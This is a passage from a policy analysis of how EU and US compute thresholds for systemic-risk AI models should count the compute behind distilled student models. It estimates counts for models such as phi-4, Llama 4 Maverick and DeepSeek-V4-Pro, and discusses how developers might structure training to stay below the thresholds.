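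Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves. A student model that meets it today may fall below it in a year, even if the model remains just as dangerous. Applying the standard also requires someone to choose the tests and decide which models count as the most advanced.

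#### The Joint Research Centre proposal

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest how to do this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The study is one of six by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They argue that test results could be more reliable than FLOP because a model's ability depends heavily on the quality of its training data. This dependence on data quality is also the main difficulty with counting compute for distilled models.

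Under this proposal, each model would be tested on a group of benchmarks and the results combined using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most. This combination is interpreted as general capability. In an example based on more than 30 models, the weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. To calculate a model's score, the regulator multiplies each weight by the model's result on that benchmark, written as a fraction, then adds the products and subtracts 5.25. A model meets the threshold if it scores at least as high as a reference model chosen by the regulator. For example, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference gives a threshold of 0.99. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a regulator would now need a newer reference.

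Earlier research found that combined scores of this kind rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues could therefore have converted their score into FLOP, but they did not need to because they compare models directly.

Suppose a student has learned mostly from a teacher's worked solutions and is stronger in mathematics and coding than in general knowledge:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Student's result | Contribution to the score |
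|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 62% | 1.61 |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science | 60% | 1.96 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard competition mathematics | 90% | 2.07 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 90% | 1.78 |

The contributions add up to 7.43, and subtracting 5.25 gives a score of 2.18, more than twice the illustrative threshold. But this student might never receive a combined score, because Hobbhahn and colleagues would save money by starting with MMLU-Pro and would stop testing any model that scores below 65%. They describe their cut-offs as illustrative, but any early cut-off based on general knowledge could miss students with narrow strengths. It would be safer to stop only when a model does badly on all the cheap tests.

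The full proposal adds two harder benchmarks, in which models fix real software faults and carry out machine-learning projects. Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated tests and update the threshold. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought that HumanEval might no longer distinguish between the best models.

The proposal assumes that concern for reputation will discourage a company from making a model do badly on purpose, since customers look at the same benchmarks. This deterrent is weaker for a specialised student. A company selling a cheap coding model could leave general knowledge out of the teacher's text, and few of its customers would mind the low MMLU-Pro result. If a company simply runs the tests badly, the proposal would let the regulator repeat them and use its own results if they were substantially better.

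#### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The criteria for this decision, listed in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, include the model's number of parameters, its training compute, the size or quality of its data, the types of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and its number of users. The Commission could therefore treat a strong teacher as evidence of good training data, without working out how many of the teacher's operations to assign to the student. It could also consider that millions of people used a student because it was cheap to run.

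Designation suits a student model that is strong in mathematics and coding but weak in general knowledge, because the Commission can weigh all the evidence instead of applying a single cut-off. However, designation is slower and less predictable than a compute threshold, and the Commission or the panel has to notice the model first. That may happen only after release, when people may better understand the full range of a model's capabilities, according to Recital 111.

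## Real distilled models counted under each rule

Developers of several distilled models publish enough information for outsiders to estimate the compute under each rule. The table gives these estimates for seven models from 2024 to 2026. Its unit is 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10 and the American threshold is 100.

| Model | How it learned | Own-run | Generation | Full inheritance | Equal split |
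|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Pruned, then distilled | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuned on DeepSeek's text | 0.72 | 0.72–0.76 | 4.1–4.6 | 1.2–1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Same text, larger base model | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.7–10.2 | 6.8–6.9 |
| phi-4 | Pre-trained largely on GPT-4o's text | 0.86 | 0.90–2.0 | 11–102 | 1.9–12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Trained alongside its teacher | 2.2 | 2.2–15 | 40–67 | 21–41 |
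| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Distilled from a larger model's logits | 1.5–1.9 | 1.6–2.5 | 8.2–9.1, plus Gemma 4's training | 4.9–5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Distilled from specialist copies of itself | At least 9.7 | At least 9.7 | At least 9.7 | At least 9.7 |

The estimates use six operations per active parameter for each training token, and two for each token that a teacher reads or writes. If a student starts from existing parameters, every column includes all the compute that trained them. The equal split divides a separate teacher's training compute among the students its developer made from it, plus the teacher itself if the developer released it. Most figures leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers seldom describe in enough detail to count.

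Under the own-run rule, six of the seven models are clearly below the EU threshold. Only phi-4 could reach the US threshold, and only under full inheritance.

### Where the rules agree

Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B has the same count under every rule because Nvidia cut it out of its own teacher. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Their own work had three steps that used much compute:

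- They fine-tuned the original model on about 100 billion tokens of Nvidia's data, because a teacher gives poorer guidance on data unlike its own. This took 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP.
- They pruned the model to 4.5 billion parameters and trained the result on 94 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10^21.
- The original model scored the same 94 billion tokens, which took 1.5 × 10^21.

Adapting the teacher took more compute than training the student, but all three steps together add only about 1% to the compute of the original model. They matter only if a law does not count the compute used to train inherited parameters. The retraining alone is one-fortieth of the lowest EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, while the total including the original model is seven times that threshold.

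The same team pruned Mistral NeMo 12B to make an 8-billion-parameter model. Its base version beat that of Llama 3.1 8B on all nine benchmarks they compare, after training on 380 billion tokens rather than Llama's 15 trillion. The 380 billion excludes Mistral NeMo's training, for which Sreenivas and colleagues give no token count. The missing count hardly matters for classification, because the pruned model is above 10^23 FLOP if Mistral NeMo trained on more than about 0.9 trillion tokens and would reach 10^25 only at about 136 trillion.

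R1-Distill-Llama-8B is also on the same side of the EU and American thresholds under every rule, although its compute count varies sixfold. It is one of six models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the dataset as 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter student on it for two or three passes took 4 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP. This is less than 0.1% of the base model's training compute, far below the one-third at which the European Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as its provider.

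A teacher with 37 billion active parameters needs 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP to write 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning question and kept only correct ones, so the true figure is higher. DeepSeek spent 5,000 Nvidia H800 hours creating the data, which sets an upper limit whatever the rejection rate. At the chip's peak 8-bit speed, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the limit is 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 5% of the student's count.

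The teacher's own training took much more compute. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 147,000 chip-hours for everything after that, which comes to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The teacher's total is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The reported hours also suggest that Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, 6.6 × 10^23 operations or a fifth of the pre-training compute, is too high. To perform that many operations in the reported 101,000 chip-hours, the chips would have needed to run at over 90% of their peak speed, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

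The reasoning examples came from a checkpoint that DeepSeek saved after the first large round of reinforcement learning, not from the finished R1. DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to train R1 itself. Adding R1's published total to the distilled models' totals would therefore include a last round of reinforcement learning that took place after the checkpoint had generated the examples. The difference in compute is small here, but it could be large for a developer that uses more compute in the final stages.

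### Where only the teacher's training matters

R1-Distill-Llama-70B was fine-tuned on the same examples, but its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, is much larger. Assuming the base model was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning and generating the examples add less than 1%. Adding the teacher's training brings the total to between 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold of 10^25.

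The top of that range assumes that DeepSeek's chips ran at full 16-bit speed after pre-training, and the bottom assumes a fifth of that speed. So under full inheritance, the legal status of a fine-tuned Llama model would depend on how fast another company's chips ran. A 5% error in Llama's token count would matter just as much. Both uncertainties are well within the EU's 30% margin, so two honest providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

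Microsoft's phi-4 is a clearer case. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, then on 250 billion more so it could handle longer texts. That comes to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, lists 21 days of training on 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips, which could have performed 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at their peak 16-bit speed. The hardware estimate matches the one from parameters and tokens if the chips achieved about 25% of that peak. A provider that assumed the more typical 50% would report 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is twice the estimate from parameters and tokens and far outside the 30% margin.

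Model-written text made up 55% of phi-4's pre-training, or about 5.5 trillion tokens. The teacher generated only a small part of that, because phi-4 trained on most of the synthetic data about 14 times and on rewritten web pages about five times. Abdin and colleagues put the synthetic datasets at about 400 billion tokens in one place, but elsewhere they list 290 billion synthetic tokens and 290 billion tokens of web rewrites, or 580 billion in total.

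OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI's estimate that generation took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute gives 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which fits a teacher with 180 to 260 billion active parameters that discarded nothing. The table uses a wider range:

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's active parameters | 50 billion | 200 billion |
| Tokens kept | 400 billion | 580 billion |
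| Share of the text kept | All | One in five |
| Generation compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

To make the data, Microsoft generated several answers to the same question and took a majority vote, and it had a model criticise and revise its own drafts. The high estimate allows for these steps. Under the generation rule, phi-4's total is 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP on the low estimate and 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP on the high one. No outsider could estimate the total to within 30%, but both figures are so far below the 10^25 threshold that the error does not matter. With a teacher of 200 billion active parameters, phi-4 would reach the threshold only if 39 of every 40 generated tokens had been discarded.

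Full inheritance requires GPT-4o's training compute, which OpenAI has not published either. With Epoch AI's estimate for generation, phi-4 exceeds the EU threshold if training GPT-4o took more than 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the American threshold if it took more than 9.9 × 10^25. The table assumes it took between 10^25 and 10^26, so phi-4 exceeds the EU threshold throughout that range. The equal split assumes, without evidence, that GPT-4o has ten users, and its result could fall on either side of the EU threshold.

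Full inheritance always gives a student a higher count than its teacher, and phi-4 is also a useful test of whether that is ever right. In Microsoft's tests, phi-4 scored 56% on GPQA's science questions, and its teacher, GPT-4o, scored 51%. On competition mathematics, the scores were 80% and 75%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. Full inheritance therefore ranks the two models correctly in the subjects Microsoft's synthetic data concentrated on, but very badly in general knowledge.

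### Where generation matters

Llama 4 Maverick is the only one of the seven whose category could change because of the teacher's outputs alone. Meta reported in April 2025 that Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and its teacher, Behemoth, has 288 billion. Assuming Maverick trained on 22 trillion tokens and Behemoth on 30 trillion, Maverick's own training took an estimated 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and Behemoth's took 5.2 × 10^25.

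Meta codistilled Maverick and Behemoth, as Epoch AI notes, and Behemoth needed a forward pass over each token for its own training. If Maverick used the probabilities from those passes, scoring the shared text took hardly any additional compute. If Behemoth had instead scored all of Maverick's tokens in a separate pass, the scoring would have taken 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the compute used for Maverick's own training. Maverick's total would then be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold.

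The European Commission's guidelines exempt a parent model's training but probably not its scoring. They do not cover codistillation, in which the same operations do both. Maverick was codistilled from Behemoth, so its total is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP if Behemoth's passes count as training and up to 1.5 × 10^25 if they count as scoring. The lower figure seems more faithful to the generation rule, which aims to count work done to produce the student's data, because Behemoth's passes would have taken place even without Maverick. The higher figure is better supported by the Commission's general principle that compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities.

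Full inheritance puts Maverick far above the EU threshold. If Maverick received Behemoth's last outputs when both models had trained on 22 trillion tokens, it inherits 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 4.0 × 10^25. If it inherits all of Behemoth's training and a separate scoring pass, the total is 6.7 × 10^25. Dividing Behemoth's training between Maverick and Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, still leaves Maverick with a total of at least 2.1 × 10^25.

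In its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), FIZ Karlsruhe, an institute that provides information services to researchers, described Behemoth as a model that exists specifically to teach smaller ones and asked whether its compute should count toward theirs. It recommended treating a distilled model as a derivative of the larger model instead of as a distinct model. Maverick would then share Behemoth's status, and nobody would need to decide which forward passes belonged to which model.

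Generating the data can also take more compute than training the student in very small projects. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a public dataset of almost 80 billion generated tokens, and several models trained only on it. The main one, Baguettotron-600M, has 594 million parameters and trained on about 157 billion tokens, nearly two passes over the dataset. Training took 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. If all the generators had 12 billion parameters, as the model that wrote the questions did, generating the dataset took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times as much.

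Both figures are far below 10^23 FLOP, but full inheritance would add the generators' training compute. The generators were existing models that the researchers had fine-tuned on text from a frontier model, so a rule that goes back two generations would also add the frontier model's training compute. A 600-million-parameter model trained on 16 chips could then exceed the EU threshold for systemic risk.

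### Where the answer stays open

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models that Nvidia released in October 2026. Super has 12 billion active parameters and starts from Nemotron 3 Super. Nvidia distilled it from Nemotron 3 Ultra on 1 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 210 billion more for Indian languages, long texts and software engineering. This new training took 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Scoring the distillation tokens with Ultra took slightly more, 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, because Ultra has 55 billion active parameters.

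The table assumes that the earlier Super model trained on 20 to 25 trillion tokens, which makes its inherited compute 1.4 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Ultra trained on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), so its training took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Nvidia also had other models translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, which produced 2.83 trillion tokens. Google's Gemma-4-31B did most of the translation. Reading the originals, writing the translations and checking their quality took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that all 31 billion parameters are active, and leaving out rewrites and a second translation model. That is six times as much as Super's new training. But Super's training budget included at most 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, some of it written by people. The count depends on how a rule treats the rest:

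| Treatment of the translated text | Added to Super's count (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Exempt, as public synthetic data | 0 |
| Only the share that Super used | At most 2 × 10^21 |
| The whole corpus | About 5 × 10^23 |

Nvidia plans to publish the corpus, so the EU exemption may apply, although the corpus was still private when Nvidia trained Super on it. Super's total under the generation rule is between 1.6 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This range is wider than the 30% margin, but Super falls in the same category at either end.

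The translation work also gives rare evidence about estimates from chip time. Nvidia cut the median time from 0.835 to 0.335 chip-hours per million tokens of English, partly through better scheduling and lower-precision arithmetic. The number of operations needed to read and write the text stayed about the same. Under the two-operation rule, each chip's speed rose from about 5.5 × 10^13 to 1.4 × 10^14 operations a second. A provider that multiplied chip-hours by one fixed speed would therefore get figures 2.5 times apart for the same text before and after the change.

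Under full inheritance, adding Ultra's training compute brings Super to between 8.2 × 10^24 and 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU threshold. Gemma 4's training compute also counts, because Gemma 4 produced the translated text, which makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in Super's whole training history. If Gemma 4 trained on more than about 10 trillion tokens, which is likely for a recent model of its size, adding its compute puts Super over the threshold.

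The smaller model, Lightning, has 3 billion active parameters and starts from Nemotron 3 Nano, but Nvidia took one small component from Nemotron 3 Super and pruned it to fit. This component predicts several tokens ahead, mainly to speed up text generation. The Commission's guidelines set no minimum number of reused parameters, so on a literal reading Lightning's count includes all of Super's training compute as well as Nano's. If Nano and Super were trained on the same number of tokens, including Super's compute multiplies the inherited total by five.

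DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes closest to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP under the rules now in force. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pre-training tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 97% of the threshold, before any post-training.

In post-training, DeepSeek first made more than ten specialists, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, by fine-tuning the base model and then applying reinforcement learning. It combined them through on-policy distillation. For each token, the student's writing takes two operations per active parameter, its training six and the specialist's scoring two. The model has about 3 × 10^23 FLOP left below the threshold, and each rule uses up that room at a different point:

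- Under the own-run rule, the student crosses after about 760 billion tokens of distillation.
- Under the generation rule, which adds the specialists' scoring, it crosses after about 610 billion.
- Under full inheritance, the specialists' training could be enough by itself. Ten specialists that each wrote and trained on 76 billion tokens would use up the room before the student's distillation began.

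Estimated from chip-hours, R1's post-training took about 6% as much compute as its pre-training. The same proportion would bring V4-Pro and its specialists to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The six-operation formula also omits the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with text length, and DeepSeek trained the model on texts of up to a million tokens. V4-Pro is therefore probably above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP under full inheritance, and perhaps under the other rules too. But the 30% margin is about ten times the gap between the estimate and the threshold, so a provider could honestly report a figure above or below it.

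Double counting also inflates the total much more with the specialists than it did for V3 and R1. Each specialist's total includes the same 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. Adding ten of those totals to the student's own gives at least 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold, although DeepSeek pre-trained the base model only once.

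## How each rule changes what developers build and sell

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute is 97% of the EU threshold. One model near a threshold doesn't prove anything about its developer's motives, but a developer that knows how regulators will count compute can plan its teacher, data and student around the rule. For each rule, the table shows one way a developer could do this, based on the running example or a model of similar size.

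| Rule | What the developer changes | Count before (FLOP) | Count after (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-run | Replaces a model trained without a teacher with an equally good student | 2.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Generation | Trains the teacher longer, so it can keep one answer in five instead of one in ten | 1.78 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Status inheritance | Stops training the teacher just below the threshold | Regulated | Not regulated |
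| Full inheritance | Trains an equally good model without a teacher | 5.14 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Equal split | Adds a tiny seventh student | 1.01 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Capability-equivalent | Lets the student score 59 instead of 64 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 |

Each change would take the model out of the EU's systemic-risk presumption if the EU used that rule. None of them has to make the model noticeably less useful or less dangerous. These changes are predicted from arithmetic, not observed at companies.

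### How developers could lower the count

Under the own-run rule, none of the teacher's compute counts toward the student. If distillation saves 60% of the compute, as in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, a student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP matches an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25. The developer therefore has a reason to train a stronger teacher, generate more answers and discard more of them.

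A developer would rarely save money by building a teacher only for this purpose. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the example teacher costs about $34 million and saves about $8 million of student training. Building it would make financial sense only if the developer expected regulation of the student to cost more than the difference, about $26 million. A developer that already has the teacher only has to pay to run it, about $1.1 million for 2 trillion tokens.

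The generation rule counts the compute used for sampling but not the compute used to train the teacher, so a developer can lower the student's count by training the teacher more and sampling less. Suppose the developer keeps one in ten of the teacher's answers, and another 10^25 FLOP of teacher training would let it keep one in five. Generation would then fall from 1.6 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP more in total, but the student's count would fall by 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a smaller teacher for longer would have a similar effect, because a smaller teacher uses less compute per token it generates.

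In the EU, publishing the dataset would remove the generation compute from the count. The developer would give up exclusive use of the text, but it might train its student first and publish later, when rivals have less to gain. A regulator could prevent this by exempting only text that was already public when the student's training began.

Full inheritance gives the developer a reason to train a model without a teacher. Matching the example student this way takes about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third more than generating the text and training the student. The extra computing costs roughly $800,000, but the model's counted compute is less than a tenth of the student's. If the law exempts the compute behind free, open resources, as Casper and colleagues propose, the developer could also switch to another developer's open model as its teacher.

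A developer that keeps its own teacher has little reason to limit the student's size, because the student's own training is less than 4% of the full-inheritance count. It also has a reason to replace several small specialized students with one large one, since each small student would need its own assessment, although the large model would cost more to run.

An equal split is the easiest rule to exploit. If six students like the one in the example share a dataset, each is just above the EU threshold. Training a seventh student with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of that dataset takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or about $4 of computing, and brings the other six below the threshold. Dividing the shared compute by tokens used does little to prevent this, because training the small model on all 2 trillion tokens costs only about $840. Dividing it by each student's own training compute does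 prevent it, because the small model's share would be about 0.01%.

Capability-equivalent compute gives developers a reason to show weaker results or to avoid testing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the second point about laws that apply only to models with dangerous properties. A company that never tests a student model's knowledge of biological weapons has no worrying result to disclose. The problem is smaller for tests of general ability, because companies publish those scores to attract customers.

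Developers could also move compute from training to use, which lowers the count under any rule that adds up training operations. *Beyond Training* points out that the existing thresholds ignore the compute a model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The developer then pays more for every answer, whereas small students are usually meant to make answers cheaper. This makes most sense for serving a few demanding users, who may also be the ones a regulator worries about.

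### The unreleased teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos consider a developer that has a model below a threshold and wants a better one. They describe three options:

- Train a larger model, cross the threshold and comply with the law.
- Use the existing model as a teacher, and try to match the larger model while staying below the threshold.
- Train a teacher above the threshold, never put it on the market, and sell only a student that is below the threshold.

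The second option requires a student that is better than its teacher. Some evidence that this is possible comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent taught by several specialists matched one trained from scratch in almost ten times fewer steps and finished 42% better. In other experiments, reusing an earlier agent reduced the training needed by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match that agent, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it. The evidence for language models is mixed. Busbridge and colleagues' students at best roughly equaled a weak teacher, while phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, in science and mathematics but not in general knowledge. The second option is therefore most plausible in subjects where a developer can check the teacher's answers.

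The third option needs no such improvement, because the teacher can be much stronger than the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call the hidden teacher "incognito" and say the plan's success depends on how well regulators verify compute reports and look for models used only inside a company. Harned, a lawyer at Fenwick, described the same plan for the EU in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* while California's SB 1047 was still pending. He added that the EU could still classify the student by its capabilities.

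Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two remedies, status inheritance and a threshold up to ten times lower for student models, and both would apply even if the teacher was never released. They argued that enforcement would be manageable because fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. They also warned that the number could grow quickly because distillation is cheap (six people developed the student model Orca).

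Status inheritance handles an unreleased teacher better than a lower threshold, which would miss a small student of a very strong teacher. But status inheritance would also give developers a new reason to hide or remove teacher text, because it applies however little of that text a student used.

### Would rules on internal use solve the problem?

A company would gain less from keeping a teacher model off the market if the law regulated the model while it was still inside the company. California and New York partly regulate models at that stage. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases the model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also covers a model's development, storage and use.

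Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the two laws require a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to others, so an unreleased teacher never needs one. But large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state confidential summaries every three months. They must also review their assessments before using a frontier model "extensively internally", a phrase that neither law defines. Having a teacher write trillions of tokens for a commercial student seems extensive, but a developer could reply that this is part of developing the student.

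The EU position is less certain. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. The rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market. Under Recital 97, a provider also does this when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which the Act defines to include the provider's own use. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

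A teacher that writes the training data for a commercial student seems essential to a product. The provider's best reply is that the Act excludes research and development on a model before its release. Kwon and Casper argue that this exclusion covers only work done before any internal or external use, and that the separate scientific research exemption does not cover commercial model development. Their reading is persuasive for a teacher that a company runs daily in its business, but less so for one that it runs once, outside the EU, to make a single dataset.

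Even if the Act applies, the European Commission might learn little about an internal teacher model. The Commission expects providers to notify it when they develop a model with systemic risk, but a provider that considers its internal teacher exempt will not do so. The code of practice requires a detailed model report only when a model goes on the market. For an internal model, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures.

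American federal proposals have similar gaps. Kwon and Casper find that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, would cover the developer of an internal model, but its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once the model left the company. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict the internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026), but the secretary would first have to know that the model exists.

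The teacher's release would still matter under internal-use rules, because those rules address the teacher's risks and not the student's. A company could report everything about its teacher, then publish a student's parameters with no safeguards. The regulator would know what the teacher could do, but the student could still reach the public without its own assessment.

### What companies have done so far

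Developers were distilling models years before any of these thresholds existed. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the method in 2015, and DistilBERT followed in 2019. Executive Order 14110 was issued in 2023.

Distillation saves companies money. The example student uses less than a tenth as much compute per token as its teacher. Using it instead of the teacher to generate 100 trillion tokens for customers saves 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $52 million at Heim and Koessler's price, which is more than the teacher cost to train. Companies would therefore distill models even if no law counted compute, so their use of distillation is not evidence that they are trying to avoid the rules.

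A delay in releasing a teacher model is also weak evidence that a developer is responding to a compute threshold. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, when no compute threshold applied. A company may delay release because it needs time for testing or because a large model would cost too much to sell.

Better evidence would be an unusual number of models just below a threshold, or a developer changing its methods soon after a law took effect. Researchers would struggle to detect an unusual number of models below a threshold, because many developers do not publish their compute and the EU accepts errors of 30% in compute estimates. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do, but do not show that any developer has done it for this reason.

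#### Firms with 49 employees

In a comparable case, French labor law has imposed many extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees, including setting up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more French firms just below this size than just above it. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues later compared companies' declarations with payroll data and attributed much of the pattern to companies under-reporting their number of employees.

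Both findings are relevant to compute because a developer can control how many tokens it trains on at least as precisely as a firm controls the size of its workforce, and it can change what it declares without changing the model. Teacher compute is also harder to check than a payroll.

But the comparison with French firms works best for developers with little to gain from crossing the threshold. For a small French firm, a fiftieth employee may not be worth the extra duties. A leading AI company competes by training much larger models, so it will usually cross a fixed threshold and comply. Its smaller student models are more like the French firms, since modest changes could keep them below the threshold.

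Frontier models have not yet tested this. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 operations in February 2025. Executive Order 14110 was no longer in force by then, and California had not yet passed SB 53, so crossing the threshold brought no duties under either.

#### Chips built to fit export limits

Export controls are a closer comparison because they involve the same industry. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which had slower connections but kept most of their processing power. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test and restricted both chips. Nvidia then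 designed another chip for the new limits.

Nvidia quickly and legally changed the feature that the rule measured while preserving much of what customers wanted. The regulator took about a year to correct the rule. A developer under the generation rule could respond the same way by choosing a teacher that generates text with less compute.

However, developers have less to gain from avoiding a compute threshold than Nvidia did from avoiding the export limits. The chip limits decided whether Nvidia could sell to a very large market, while crossing a compute threshold usually means more reporting and testing. Developers do have a better chance of hiding that they crossed a threshold, because officials can measure a chip's speed directly but cannot tell how much compute went into a teacher by inspecting its student.

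### Effects on the market

The own-run rule favors companies that have already paid for a teacher. Such a company could train a student with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and 2 trillion tokens of its teacher's text for about $6.7 million. A new company without access to a teacher would spend about $14 million on an equally good model, and that model would be above the EU threshold. The established company may still have duties for its teacher, so its advantage is smaller than these figures suggest.

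*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argues that compute thresholds are attractive partly because they exempt small developers automatically. Full inheritance would weaken this exemption, because a university group that bought a few thousand answers from a frontier model to train its own model could inherit the frontier model's compute count. If Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources applied, the group would have a strong reason to use an open teacher instead, even a worse one.

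Customers would demand different things from companies that sell model outputs, depending on the rule. Under the generation rule, sellers willing to disclose their active parameter counts and rejection rates would have an advantage over those that weren't. Under a full-inheritance rule that covered purchased text, a seller whose teacher was good but low in compute could advertise that.

The supply of outside teachers also depends on rules unrelated to thresholds. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado) describes American measures against unauthorized distillation, which could reduce that supply if they are too broad. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies are also buying other people's conversations with models, which is hard to stop. The developer of a student trained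 on resold conversations might not know which model wrote them.

Exempting open datasets would encourage companies to publish more of them. Small developers could then train for free on text that was expensive to generate. But a large company could also publish text mainly to lower its own compute count, while keeping the details of its teacher secret. Requiring publishers to state which model wrote the text and how many tokens they discarded would make the exemption more useful.

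#### Records for small firms

Record-keeping costs fall most heavily on small firms, because tracking a dataset's history takes about as much work for a small student model as for a large one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounts could be burdensome and could expose sensitive information.

Under the own-run and generation rules, a regulator could exempt most small firms from keeping detailed compute records if their computing bills fell below a set limit. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a company that spends $1 million on all its computing can have used only about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit would need to leave a wide margin for cheaper chips, and bought text would need separate treatment. A spending limit would not work under full inheritance, because $10 worth of a teacher's answers can add 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP to the student's count.

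#### Different rules in different places

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could count compute differently, so that one state regulates a model and another does not. California, New York and Illinois have mostly avoided this by using the same wording. They differ more from the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower and compute used to generate data that isn't public counts toward it.

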